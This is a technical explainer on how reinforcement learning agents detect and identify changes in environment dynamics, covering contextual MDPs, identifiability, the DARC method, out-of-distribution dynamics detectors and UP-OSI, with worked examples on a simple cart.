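# Inferring a dynamics gap from observations in reinforcement learning: context inference, system identification and their limits

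## Hidden dynamics and what transitions reveal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A dynamics gap is a difference between the physics of the environment where the agent trained and the physics of the one where it has to act. For robots, most of the trial and error takes place in a simulator. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would take months of continuous running on real hardware. The simulator's masses, frictions and motor strengths never quite match the real ones, which also change as motors heat up and payloads vary.

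The agent usually cannot measure these quantities directly, but it can often infer which physics it faces from a record of its actions and what happened after them. Whether it needs to do this, how much it can infer and how quickly all depend on the system, the sensors and the actions it takes.

### States, actions and contexts

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that, given s and a, the probability of the next state does not depend on anything earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected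 total reward. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A dynamics gap exists when the transition distribution in deployment differs from the one in training for at least some states and actions.

Take a cart on a rail. Its state is its velocity, its action is a push command u, and over each time step of length Δt the velocity changes by

Δv = (g·u/m)·Δt + noise

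where m is the cart's mass and g is the motor gain, the force that the motor delivers per unit of command (it has nothing to do with gravity here). The agent sees the velocity and its own command. It sees neither g nor m. If it trained on a cart with g/m = 1.0 and now drives one with g/m = 1.2, the same push speeds the cart up 20% more than it used to.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gives a general model of this kind of situation. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, plus a function that assigns one member of the family to each value of a context c. At the start of each episode (one run of the task), the environment picks a context by any method, random or adversarial, and keeps it until the episode ends. In the version the paper studies, the agent never sees the context. The motivating example is a website whose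 visitors behave differently according to age or gender.

Two years earlier, *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) had defined a closely related model with physical systems in mind. In a hidden-parameter MDP, the context is a short vector θ, such as the weight and length of a bat that the agent must swing. θ is drawn from a prior distribution at the start of each task instance and stays fixed until the next. The reward function is the same in every instance, and only the dynamics vary.

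Both models are special cases of the partially observable MDP, in which some of the state is hidden. They are easier than the general case because the hidden part is fixed within each episode, so the agent estimates a constant rather than tracking a quantity that changes.

### Detecting, identifying, acting

An agent that meets a dynamics gap may have to do up to three things: detect the gap, identify which context now holds, and act well by choosing actions that suit that context. Methods that do one of these well can be poor at the others. Detection only requires noticing that transitions no longer follow the familiar distribution, for example that the cart's velocity changes now average 0.12 m/s instead of 0.10.

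The statistical literature uses separate notation for detecting a change and identifying what it changed to. For example, *Asymptotic theory of sequential detection and identification in the hidden Markov models* (2013) has one unknown for when the change occurs and another for which of several alternatives follows it. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris avoid the detection problem by assuming that their agent knows when it has picked up a new bat.

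Hallak and colleagues propose a scheme that sorts past episodes into clusters, one per context, and estimates a transition model for each. In a new episode, the agent first explores to find the model nearest to what it has seen, then follows that model's policy until the end. Because the agent loses reward while exploring in every episode, its total loss compared with an agent that knows the context from the start grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however good the models become. The scheme also needs long episodes. In a simulation with five contexts and 100 states, clustering failed outright when episodes ran for fewer than about 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000. Adding more short episodes did not prevent the failure.

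A more accurate estimate of the dynamics does not guarantee a better policy, either. *AdaptSim* (2023) compared fitting a simulator to the target environment's dynamics with searching for simulator settings that led to good task performance. In four target environments outside the range of training conditions, the fitted simulator came closer to the true dynamics but produced worse policies. In a bottle-pushing task, it tended to underestimate friction, so the robot pushed too gently. When no simulator setting reproduces reality exactly, the task may be sensitive to the errors that remain.

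### How evidence accumulates

Suppose the agent begins with a prior p(c), its probability for each context before it has moved. After a history h of t transitions, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, c) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁, c) · … · p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, c)

where ∝ means "proportional to": the agent multiplies the factors for each context and rescales the results to sum to one. The probabilities of the agent's own actions do not appear. It chose them on the strength of what it had already seen, without access to the context, so they contribute the same factor to every context and the rescaling removes them. The starting state drops out too if all contexts share one starting distribution.

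To compare two contexts, take the ratio of their probabilities and then the logarithm:

log [p(c₁ | h) / p(c₀ | h)] = log [p(c₁) / p(c₀)] + Σ log [p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c₁) / p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c₀)]

Each transition adds its log-likelihood ratio to the sum. This term is positive if the transition was more likely under c₁ and negative if it was more likely under c₀, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. When c₁ is the true context, the expected size of a term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which measures how far apart they are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) groups the expected value of the same sum by kind of transition, weighting each kind's log ratio by how often it occurs. The expected total therefore depends on where the agent goes, what it does there and how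 long it watches.

For the cart, suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, Δt is 0.1 s, the push u is 1, and the two candidate ratios are 1.0 and 1.2. The average velocity change per step is then 0.10 m/s under the lower ratio and 0.12 m/s under the higher, a difference much smaller than the noise's standard deviation. The log-likelihood ratio for an observed change x is 8·(x − 0.11). A change of 0.15 m/s adds 0.32 nats in favour of the higher ratio, and a change of 0.06 m/s subtracts 0.40. If the higher ratio is the true one, x averages 0.12 and each step adds 0.08 nats on average. To go from even odds to 95%, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1, or 2.94 nats, which takes about 37 steps, or 3.7 seconds.

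That figure is an average, but each term has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, five times its mean. The total after 37 steps is therefore about 3.0 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.4. In about one run in nine, the evidence still favours the wrong ratio at that point.

The evidence per step equals the squared difference between the two predictions divided by twice the noise variance. Doubling the push doubles the difference and quadruples the evidence, so with u = 2 each step gives 0.32 nats and reaching 95% confidence takes about 9 steps. With u = 0 both candidates predict the same thing, so the agent stays at even odds however long it watches the cart. Excitation is the engineering term for the degree to which actions make the effects of unknown parameters show in the data, and choosing actions for what they reveal is a separate problem.

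The same arithmetic holds when the context is continuous. In the model of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, the agent's belief about the hidden weights is a normal distribution. Each transition increases the precision of that belief (the inverse of its variance) by an amount that depends on the state and action but not on the outcome. For the cart at u = 1, the increase is (u·Δt/0.05)² = 4 per step, so if the agent starts with no prior information, the standard deviation of its belief about g/m is 0.05 after 100 steps and 0.005 after 10,000.

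All this assumes that the agent has the right model for each context. Hallak and colleagues bound the chance of picking the wrong context when the models are estimates with error up to ε. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of exploratory steps times (D/2 − ε)², where D is the smallest difference between any two contexts' transition distributions. It holds only if ε is less than half of D.

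### Only the ratio

Ten thousand pushes determine g/m to within about half a percent but do not separate g from m. A cart with g = 1 and m = 1 and a cart with g = 2 and m = 2 have the same distribution of velocity changes under every push, so the log-likelihood ratio between them is zero for every transition. A Bayesian agent's belief about the pair concentrates on the line where g/m has the right value, and its spread along that line comes entirely from the prior. The agent can still compute an average for the mass, and this estimate may look precise if the prior was narrow.

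A parameter is identifiable if different values of it give different distributions of observations under the actions taken. The ratio g/m is identifiable while the agent pushes, but not while u stays at zero. The mass alone is not identifiable under any sequence of pushes, so it lacks structural identifiability, a concept that *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) traces to work by Bellman and Åström in 1970. Practical identifiability also depends on whether the available data are good enough for a precise estimate. *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI* notes, for models used in medical imaging, that data quality does not matter if the model's structure does not allow a unique answer.

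Changing the system or the measurements does help. If bolting a 1 kg weight to the cart lowers the ratio from 1 to 1/2, the cart's own mass is 1 kg. If the ratio falls only to 2/3, the mass is 2 kg.

Real machines have the same ambiguity. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, fit a simulator to recordings of a legged robot swinging its legs in the air. They point out that multiplying a joint's inertia, its damping and both gains of its position controller by a common factor leaves the predicted trajectory unchanged. They therefore treat the gains as known instead of fitting them. In robot arms, according to *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026), only certain linear combinations of the links' masses, centres of mass and inertias are identifiable, whatever estimator is used. The arrangement of the joints determines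 which combinations these are. *FoLaSim* (2026) adds that identification in general depends on the observations as well as the excitation, so a poor choice of sensors can hide a parameter that the motion would otherwise reveal.

This often doesn't matter for control. If two carts respond identically to every push, any policy gets the same reward on both, provided the reward depends only on velocity and push. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) builds on this by treating parameter settings with nearly the same task-relevant dynamics as one equivalence class and making that class the learning target. For the cart, each class is a line of constant g/m. The mass would matter if the reward or a safety limit depended on it, for example through the force of a collision.

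### Named parameters and latents

System identification is the estimation of a dynamical system's parameters from its recorded inputs and outputs. In the offline form that Bao and colleagues describe, engineers record the real robot's motion, search for the simulator parameters that best reproduce it, and only then train the policy. The online form runs while the robot acts and can be explicit or implicit. An explicit method uses the recent history to estimate named physical parameters, such as mass, which it passes to the policy. An implicit method encodes that history as a latent, a vector whose entries have no assigned physical meaning, and the policy learns to use it.

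An explicit estimate of mass can be checked on a set of scales or put into a simulator. But the cart data don't determine the mass, so an explicit method that has to report one must take it from another source. An implicit method can encode g/m without estimating the mass itself.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, found something close to this in a flying robot. They trained a small neural network with memory to imitate 1,000 specialist policies, each expert at flying a different simulated quadrotor, but never trained it to estimate a physical parameter. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe, a small model that reads a known quantity from the network's internal state, to predict each quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the quadrotor's version of g/m. The probe accounted for about 95% of the variance on held-out data (R² = 0.949). They remark that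 the policy needs to infer only the parts of the dynamics that affect how the quadrotor responds to commands, which can be ratios like this one or aggregates of motor delays and thrust curves. The probe's success shows that the information is present in the network's memory but does not by itself show that the policy uses it, though the same network did fly ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg without retraining.

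Latents are harder to interpret than a single good probe suggests. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length and let their model infer the hidden factors. One factor rose with both mass and length, whose product appears in many terms of the equations of motion, while another varied with mass alone. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ada-Diffuser* that, under certain assumptions, four consecutive observations are enough to recover a hidden context, even one that changes over time, but only up to an invertible transformation. A latent for the cart might therefore hold g/m, its logarithm or its negative reciprocal. A policy trained on the latent can work equally well with any of these, but a person needs labelled examples to read the mass or the gain from it.

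### Doing without an estimate

An agent may also ignore the gap and follow a robust policy, a fixed rule from state to action that does acceptably in every context the agent is likely to meet. An adaptive policy instead changes its behaviour according to what the agent can infer about the context from the history. The usual way to get robustness is domain randomization, which means training in a simulator whose physical parameters take new random values in each episode. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this for a cart with a pole, drawing the cart's mass from a normal distribution around 0.38 kg and the motor's torque constant from another around 0.00767 N·m/A. It also randomizes gravity, pole length and several other quantities.

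Robustness is enough when the same action is right in every context. In the balancing task of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, a pole falling to the left needs a push to the left whatever it weighs, and changing its mass or length did not change the best policy. But in their second task, swinging a two-part pendulum upright, a policy learned with one pair of masses generally did badly with another. The agent that estimated the hidden factors reached near-optimal performance on this task in 5 episodes, while one that started from a single model averaged over all the training data took 15.

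Feedback also reduces the need to know g/m. Suppose a controller drives the cart toward a target velocity by setting u to 5 times the shortfall in m/s. Ignoring noise, each step multiplies the shortfall by 1 − 5·(g/m)·Δt, which is 0.5 for a ratio of 1.0 and 0.4 for a ratio of 1.2. If both carts start 0.2 m/s too slow, they are within 0.01 m/s of the target after five steps, while telling them apart at u = 1 takes 37. Knowing the ratio would matter if the controller had only one push and could not correct it.

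Robustness makes a policy more cautious than some environments require. Eschmann and colleagues describe how this happens with quadrotors. If a flight state is dangerous for the weakest quadrotors in the training set, a policy that cannot tell which quadrotor it is flying has to take the rescuing action every time, even on one agile enough to carry on. Biedenkapp, in *Contextual Intelligence*, makes the related point that such a policy learns what works well on average and may not be the best choice in any single environment.

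Widening the range of training conditions does not reliably help either. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested three learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with training conditions either fixed or randomized over one of four increasingly wide ranges. Randomization often improved transfer to altered dynamics, but the widest ranges did not consistently outperform the narrower ones, even where only the wide ranges covered the test conditions. They attribute this to a trade-off, since a wider range makes the learning problem harder and spreads the agent's experience more thinly.

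For episodes that end before the agent can identify the context, Hallak and colleagues suggest optimizing the worst case over all contexts, though they add that the exact computation is intractable in their setting.

Robustness fails altogether when two contexts require opposite actions in the same state. Biedenkapp gives a minimal example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent receives a reward only if they differ. Without the context, the agent can do no better than guess. The same problem arises if the cart's motor is wired backwards, so that the ratio is −1. The feedback rule now multiplies the shortfall by 1.5 at every step, and any push that brings a normal cart nearer its target drives the reversed one further away. A policy that reads only the current velocity must fail on one of the two. An agent that remembers its last push can easily tell them apart,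 because the velocities predicted for the two carts now differ by 0.2 m/s, four times the standard deviation of the noise. A single step at u = 1 provides 8 nats of evidence on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% above 99.9%.

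## Detecting a change: transition classifiers and anomaly detectors

An agent needs the probability of each transition under two contexts to compute their log-likelihood ratio, but a black-box simulator and a few recordings from a real robot provide only samples. A classifier trained to distinguish samples from the two environments can estimate the ratio. If the only samples available are from the training environment, a detector can at most flag transitions that look different from them.

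### Rewards from classifiers

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) uses the ratio to change what an agent learns. In Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC), the agent trains in a source environment, usually a simulator, and collects a small number of transitions from the target environment, where it must perform. The two environments differ only in their dynamics.

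The agent should behave in a way that earns a high reward in the source and would also be likely in the target. DARC expresses this with a desired distribution over whole trajectories, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the target dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. The agent then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own source trajectories to that distribution. Written out, this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning in the source, with a bonus for varied actions and an extra reward on each transition:

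Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

The correction is zero when a transition is equally likely in both environments, and a large penalty when the transition is possible in the simulator but almost never happens in the target.

DARC estimates Δr without modelling either distribution. One classifier receives s, a and s′ and outputs the probability that the transition came from the target. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

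p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′) = [p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)] · [p(s, a | target) p(target) / (p(s, a | source) p(source))]

The last bracket has nothing to do with dynamics. It measures how much more often this state and action turn up in the target data, and it equals p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a), which another classifier can learn from s and a alone. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

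Δr = log p(target | s, a, s′) − log p(source | s, a, s′) − log p(target | s, a) + log p(source | s, a)

For example, let the source be the cart with g/m = 1.0 and the target the cart with g/m = 1.2. Suppose the data contain the same mix of pushes for both carts, but ten source transitions for every target transition, as in DARC. For a velocity change of 0.15 m/s at u = 1, an ideal classifier that receives the whole transition gives the target a probability of 12%, and one that receives only the state and push gives it 9%. Both probabilities are low mainly because target data are scarce. Their log odds differ by 0.32 nats, which is the log-likelihood ratio of that transition.

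The subtraction matters when the two datasets cover different situations. If the target recordings contain more hard pushes, a classifier that receives whole transitions will associate hard pushes with the target even if the physics are identical. This is a state shift, a difference in which states and actions occur rather than in what follows them. On a simulated arm with a broken joint, DARC did considerably worse without the classifier that corrects for this shift.

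The classifier also needs the action as an input. Eysenbach and colleagues built a gridworld in which "up" and "down" swap their effects in one state, and collected data with random actions, so that each state led to the same mix of next states in both environments. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials, while an earlier method whose classifier ignores the action succeeded in none. Similarly, if a cart's motor is wired backwards and pushes of +1 and −1 are equally common, its velocity changes look normal until one matches them to the pushes.

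### What DARC can correct

The main experiments used three simulated robots that were intact in the source and had a broken joint in the target: an arm, a two-legged runner called the half cheetah and a four-legged "ant". In a fourth task, an obstacle stopped the half cheetah from running backwards, but only in the target. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final performance of reinforcement learning run directly in the target, with 5 to 10 times fewer target transitions. Policies trained only in the source did much worse. But on the broken arm and broken half cheetah, continuing to train a source policy on target data worked as well as DARC.

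In one run on the arm, Eysenbach and colleagues left out the correction for the first 100,000 steps. The average Δr fell steadily as the agent learned to rely on the joint that would not work in the target. Once they added the correction, Δr rose again, reaching zero at around a million steps. By then the agent was using only movements possible in both environments.

DARC's policy is provably near-optimal in the target if the best target policy would earn nearly the same reward in the source. The proof also assumes that every transition possible in the target is possible in the source. An intact source robot and a target robot with a broken joint fit these conditions well, because the intact robot can always choose not to move that joint.

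DARC suits other gaps less well. Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023), in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, found that it seems to work mainly when the source matches the target accurately in some regions and not in others. In the example of the two carts, every push affects them differently, and the average correction in the source is −0.08·u² per step. DARC therefore discourages pushing, especially hard pushing, although the right adjustment is to make the same pushes at five-sixths strength.

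To learn about the gap, DARC also needs transitions labelled as coming from the target environment. It uses them only in training, and the finished policy cannot detect a further change.

### Alarms from the training dynamics alone

A robot whose motor weakens mid-task has no labelled data from its new condition. Out-of-distribution dynamics detection addresses this case by training a detector on normal transitions. The detector gives each new transition an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because it has no second context to compare with, the score measures only how poorly the transition fits the training dynamics.

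The most direct score is prediction error. PEDM, a detector that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict a distribution over the next state from the current state and action. In the version that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew test in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), each network draws several candidate next states ŝ, and the score is the smallest squared distance between any candidate and the real outcome:

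z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

Taking the minimum keeps the score low if any candidate lands close, so the detector tolerates noise that the networks have learned to expect.

Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Small gaps are hard to detect from single transitions. For the cart at u = 1, scoring each step by how far the velocity change exceeds the expected 0.10 m/s gives an AUROC of only 0.61 when the ratio rises to 1.2.

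Mittag and colleagues found a similar pattern on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They multiplied every change of state by a constant, starting a third of the way through the episode. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 for a factor of 1.15 and 0.93 for a factor of 2.2. When they rescaled only the steps on which the main engine fired, the best of eight detectors had an AUROC of only 0.64.

A learned model may predict badly because the agent is in a state it rarely met in training or because the environment's transition function has changed. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two cases. For example, a cart that moves faster than ever before is in an unfamiliar state even if its motor and mass have not changed. The size of the prediction error does not show which cause is responsible.

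Their detector is meant to catch both. It consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a latent and reconstruct it given the current state. They tend to reconstruct the next state poorly when the pair of states was rare in training. They don't take the action as an input because the fixed policy determines it from the current state. The detector stores the reconstruction errors from a run in the training environment and later flags a transition if all five networks' errors reach a threshold chosen from the stored errors. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, where δ is the fraction of stored errors below the threshold.

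To guarantee 95% detection, the threshold must be the 5th percentile of normal errors, so a single network would also flag about 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers that figure, but Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-positive rate. The guarantee also assumes that changed dynamics produce errors at least as large as normal ones, because normal data alone cannot limit the number of missed changes. This assumption could fail if, for instance, extra friction made a machine's motion smoother and easier to reconstruct.

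In their tests, with 2,000 episodes for each of four environments, the detector was better at finding unfamiliar states than changed dynamics in all four. For the ant, its AUROC was 0.94 for unfamiliar states and 0.81 for changed dynamics. When physical parameters such as gravity and wind changed, it scored 0.71 on LunarLander, compared with 0.63 for PEDM, and both scored 0.70 on a pendulum.

### Two statistics instead of a model

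Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, drop the dynamics model altogether. For each state variable, their detector takes the last 10 values and computes their mean and a measure of how similar the newest value x_w is to the earlier values x_i:

k = A · exp(−Σ(x_w − x_i)² / σ²)

The constants A and σ set the scale and sensitivity. The mean responds to a lasting offset, and k responds to a change in how the variable moves from step to step. An isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separate unusual points from the rest in few splits, turns the two statistics into an anomaly score for each variable. DEEDEE averages these scores over all state variables. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier detector of the same design that computes 794 statistics per variable.

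One set of benchmarks disturbs the state with time-correlated noise before each transition, which alters the dynamics. Across 12 such conditions on a pole on a cart and a robot arm, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. It beat PEDM in all 12 and DEXTER in 10. When the noise affected only the observations, it beat PEDM in 11 of 12 conditions.

The order reversed for severe disturbances to the arm's actions or to the forces on it. PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in these four cases, and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72, probably because DEEDEE ignores the action. It can detect a rescaled motor only after the arm's path has become unusual, whereas PEDM compares each outcome with the command that produced it. However, PEDM scored only 0.56 on a severe change in body mass, compared with DEEDEE's 0.72.

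### Scores that rise without a fault

In the DEEDEE experiments, each test episode begins normally and an anomaly starts partway through. Every later step counts as anomalous, so the AUROC partly compares late steps with early ones. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) object to this kind of comparison because a learned model's error also drifts during normal episodes. The error typically rises later in the episode, particularly near the end or when a robot makes contact with something. A detector can get a good AUROC from this drift even if the anomaly has no effect on its scores.

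Their remedy is to pair every faulty episode with a clean one that has the same random seed, and to compare the two at the same time step, for example step 300 with step 300. To see how much drift alone could affect the results, they also labelled the later steps of entirely clean episodes as faulty. Eight of 15 detectors, including PEDM and their own new one, "detected" the nonexistent fault.

The effect on reported results can be large. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge. Its average AUROC fell from 0.901 by the usual comparison to 0.539 with matched times, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. They have not tested DEEDEE this way. On clean runs, the divergence detector scored 0.812, whereas DEXTER passed the clean-run check.

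The new detector, ACTI, fits one model that predicts s′ from s and a, and another that predicts s from s′ and a. It computes the difference between their log-likelihoods, then how many standard deviations that difference is from its normal value at the same point in an episode. The score is the average of this deviation over the last 20 steps. Across six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each, ACTI had a matched-time AUROC of 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. It also scored transitions more than 100 times faster.

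Without the backward model, the detector had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward model. The largest gain they measured came from averaging over more steps. Widening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC by 0.040. Averaging also helps with the cart, where taking the mean of the velocity changes over 20 steps cuts the noise from 0.05 to 0.011 m/s and raises the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.90.

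Including the action added only 0.010, compared with an estimated 0.09 in a pilot study without matched times. The policies in these tests nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action gave the model little new information.

The average of 0.958 is a poor measure of how well ACTI detects changed physics. It covers only noisy sensors, missing readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator, because no other faults met the paper's criteria in every environment. On LunarLander, ACTI scored 0.805 and PEDM 0.790 when the dynamics were rescaled abruptly, and 0.724 and 0.729 when they were rescaled gradually. There are no such results for the half cheetah, the ant or the simulated humanoid, where strong rescaling made the simulation numerically unstable.

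### False alarms

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working alarm needs one. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 normal steps. At 100 steps a second, that is one false alarm every 10 seconds on average, or 360 an hour. Reducing this to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 360,000.

The thresholds in the ACTI study allowed far more false alarms. Nearly all the detectors, including ACTI, raised an alarm on about 5% of normal steps, which would be five false alarms a second at 100 steps a second. After a fault, ACTI took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm, while an alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take about 20.

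A stricter threshold delays true alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM's threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal transition. Its average delay was 272 steps, with episodes without an alarm counted as 334 steps, the number remaining after the fault. This was the longest delay of the eight detectors, although PEDM also had the best matched-time AUROC. A looser threshold can cause more false alarms. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one detector reacted sooner than the method the paper favours, but its alarms were highly unstable, with roughly 300 detections before and after the change.

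Accumulating evidence over many steps can ease this trade-off. The cumulative-sum test, which Page published in 1954, keeps a running total

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − κ)

where eₜ is the latest error, ν its normal average and κ a small margin. Errors that stay slightly too high eventually push the total over the threshold, while an isolated spike soon drains away. The test still depends on monitoring the right quantity. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a cumulative-sum detector had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

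### What an alarm leaves open

Some changes are undetectable at any threshold. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that the normal and changed systems may produce exactly the same distribution of trajectories under the deployed policy, as the two carts do while u stays at zero.

When an alarm goes off, the agent can stop, hand over to a person or switch to a cautious backup controller. To carry on with the task, it has to know what changed, and an error score may not be enough to tell. In the cart example, the mean squared prediction error at u = 1 rises from 0.0025 to 0.0029 (m/s)² whether the ratio goes from 1.0 up to 1.2 or down to 0.8. The agent needs to push more gently if the ratio rose and harder if it fell, so it has to estimate the ratio before it can adjust.

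## Estimating physical parameters: UP-OSI

An agent that estimates physical parameters also needs a policy that can use the estimates. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained the estimator and the policy separately, then combined them in a system called UP-OSI. The universal policy (UP) receives the current state and a vector μ of physical parameters, such as friction or mass, and outputs an action. The online system identification network (OSI) receives the current state and three steps of recent states and actions, and outputs an estimate of μ. At every time step, OSI makes a new estimate and the policy uses it to choose an action.

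### Training the policy and the identifier

Training the universal policy differs from ordinary domain randomization only in that the policy receives the randomly drawn μ as an input, so it can learn a different behaviour for each μ instead of one compromise. Trust region policy optimization, a standard algorithm, improves the policy using the rewards it collects. Yu and colleagues had first trained separate policies for individual values of μ and fitted one regression model to them. The result generalized poorly because a small change in a parameter sometimes required a drastically different policy.

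The identifier learns by regression. For each of many random values μ̄, the simulator runs with μ̄, the universal policy also receives μ̄, and the training set stores short pieces of the run labelled with μ̄. The network φ then minimizes

Σ ‖φ(H) − μ̄‖²

where H is a piece of history and φ(H) is the estimate. The labels cost nothing, because the simulator sets the parameters itself. Collecting only runs of the universal policy also keeps the amount of data manageable, since the identifier needs to be accurate only for motions likely to occur in the task.

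Because the network is trained on squared error, its best output for a history that fits several values of μ̄ is the average of μ̄ over all training runs with that history. The output therefore depends on the training range as well as on the evidence. Suppose the cart's ratio g/m is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, with the same noise as before. Three steps at u = 1 measure the ratio with a standard deviation of 0.29, the same as that of the training values. The best linear estimator therefore gives equal weight to the measurement and to the middle of the range, so for a cart with a ratio of 1.4 it outputs 1.2 on average. Yu and colleagues assumed deterministic dynamics, which removes this source of error. Under that assumption, three steps are the minimum for learning a system in which forces determine accelerations.

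### Runs driven by wrong estimates

The universal policy performed much worse with the first version of the identifier than with the true μ. During training, the policy had always received parameters that matched the simulator's. In use, an error by the identifier makes the policy act for the wrong physics, and the resulting motion is unlike anything in the training data. For example, the data might contain hopping robots that move cautiously on a slippery floor and boldly on a rough one, but none that move boldly on a slippery floor because of a wrong friction estimate. The identifier's next estimate may then be even worse.

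Yu and colleagues addressed this by adding such cases to the training data. They again ran the simulator with a true value μ̄, but gave the policy the identifier's current estimate μ̂. The label was still μ̄, so the identifier learned to recover the true value from motion that its own errors had produced. They mixed these runs with the earlier ones, retrained the identifier and repeated the process, using 30 values of μ in each round and five seconds of motion for each value. After three to five rounds, the combined system performed nearly as well as the universal policy with the true μ.

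The loop has the same structure as DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions. If it errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts for T steps itself, because one mistake can lead it into states it was not trained on. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. DAgger lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in the states it reaches, and retrains on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then grows only linearly with T, provided the expert can recover quickly from the learner's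 mistakes, but there is no corresponding proof for UP-OSI.

### Four tasks and a slippery stretch

Yu and colleagues tested UP-OSI on four simulated tasks:

- A cart had to balance two linked poles, each 0.5 m long. The centre of mass of the lower pole was up to 0.6 m to either side of its geometric centre.
- A robot arm had to throw a block of unknown mass to a height of 2 m and no higher.
- A one-legged hopper had to travel as fast as possible on a floor with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0.
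- A cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The pole was 0.2 to 0.8 m long, with a weight of 0.1 to 1.0 kg at its tip. The identifier also had to estimate the system's velocities, which made four unknowns in all.

On these tasks, UP-OSI performed nearly as well as the universal policy given the true μ. On the double pendulum, it also outperformed a policy trained on the same range of pendulums without μ as an input. On the hopper, the universal policy performed well only when friction was between about 0.6 and 1.0, even when given the true value, so this limit came from the policy rather than the identifier.

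Yu and colleagues also tested UP-OSI on a hopper when friction changed during a run. The track's friction coefficient was 0.9 except between 20 and 30 metres, where they tried a range of other values. UP-OSI did about as well as the policy that received the true friction at every moment, and sometimes better. The same policy with its friction input fixed at 0.9 did worse. In a run where the coefficient on the middle stretch was 0.55, UP-OSI's estimates followed the change, although friction had never varied within a training run.

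The short history helps when the floor changes. The identifier's input contains only the last three steps, so data from the old floor drops out almost at once. Bayes' rule applied to a fixed context would keep counting the evidence from the first 20 metres. With noisy sensors, however, three steps may be too few for a precise estimate.

### Better than the true parameters

Yu and colleagues treated the universal policy given the true μ as an informal upper limit on UP-OSI's performance. But when they tested the swing-up task outside its training range, increasing pole length from 0.8 to 1.4 m and tip weight from 1.0 to 1.9 kg together, UP-OSI did significantly better than the policy given the true μ.

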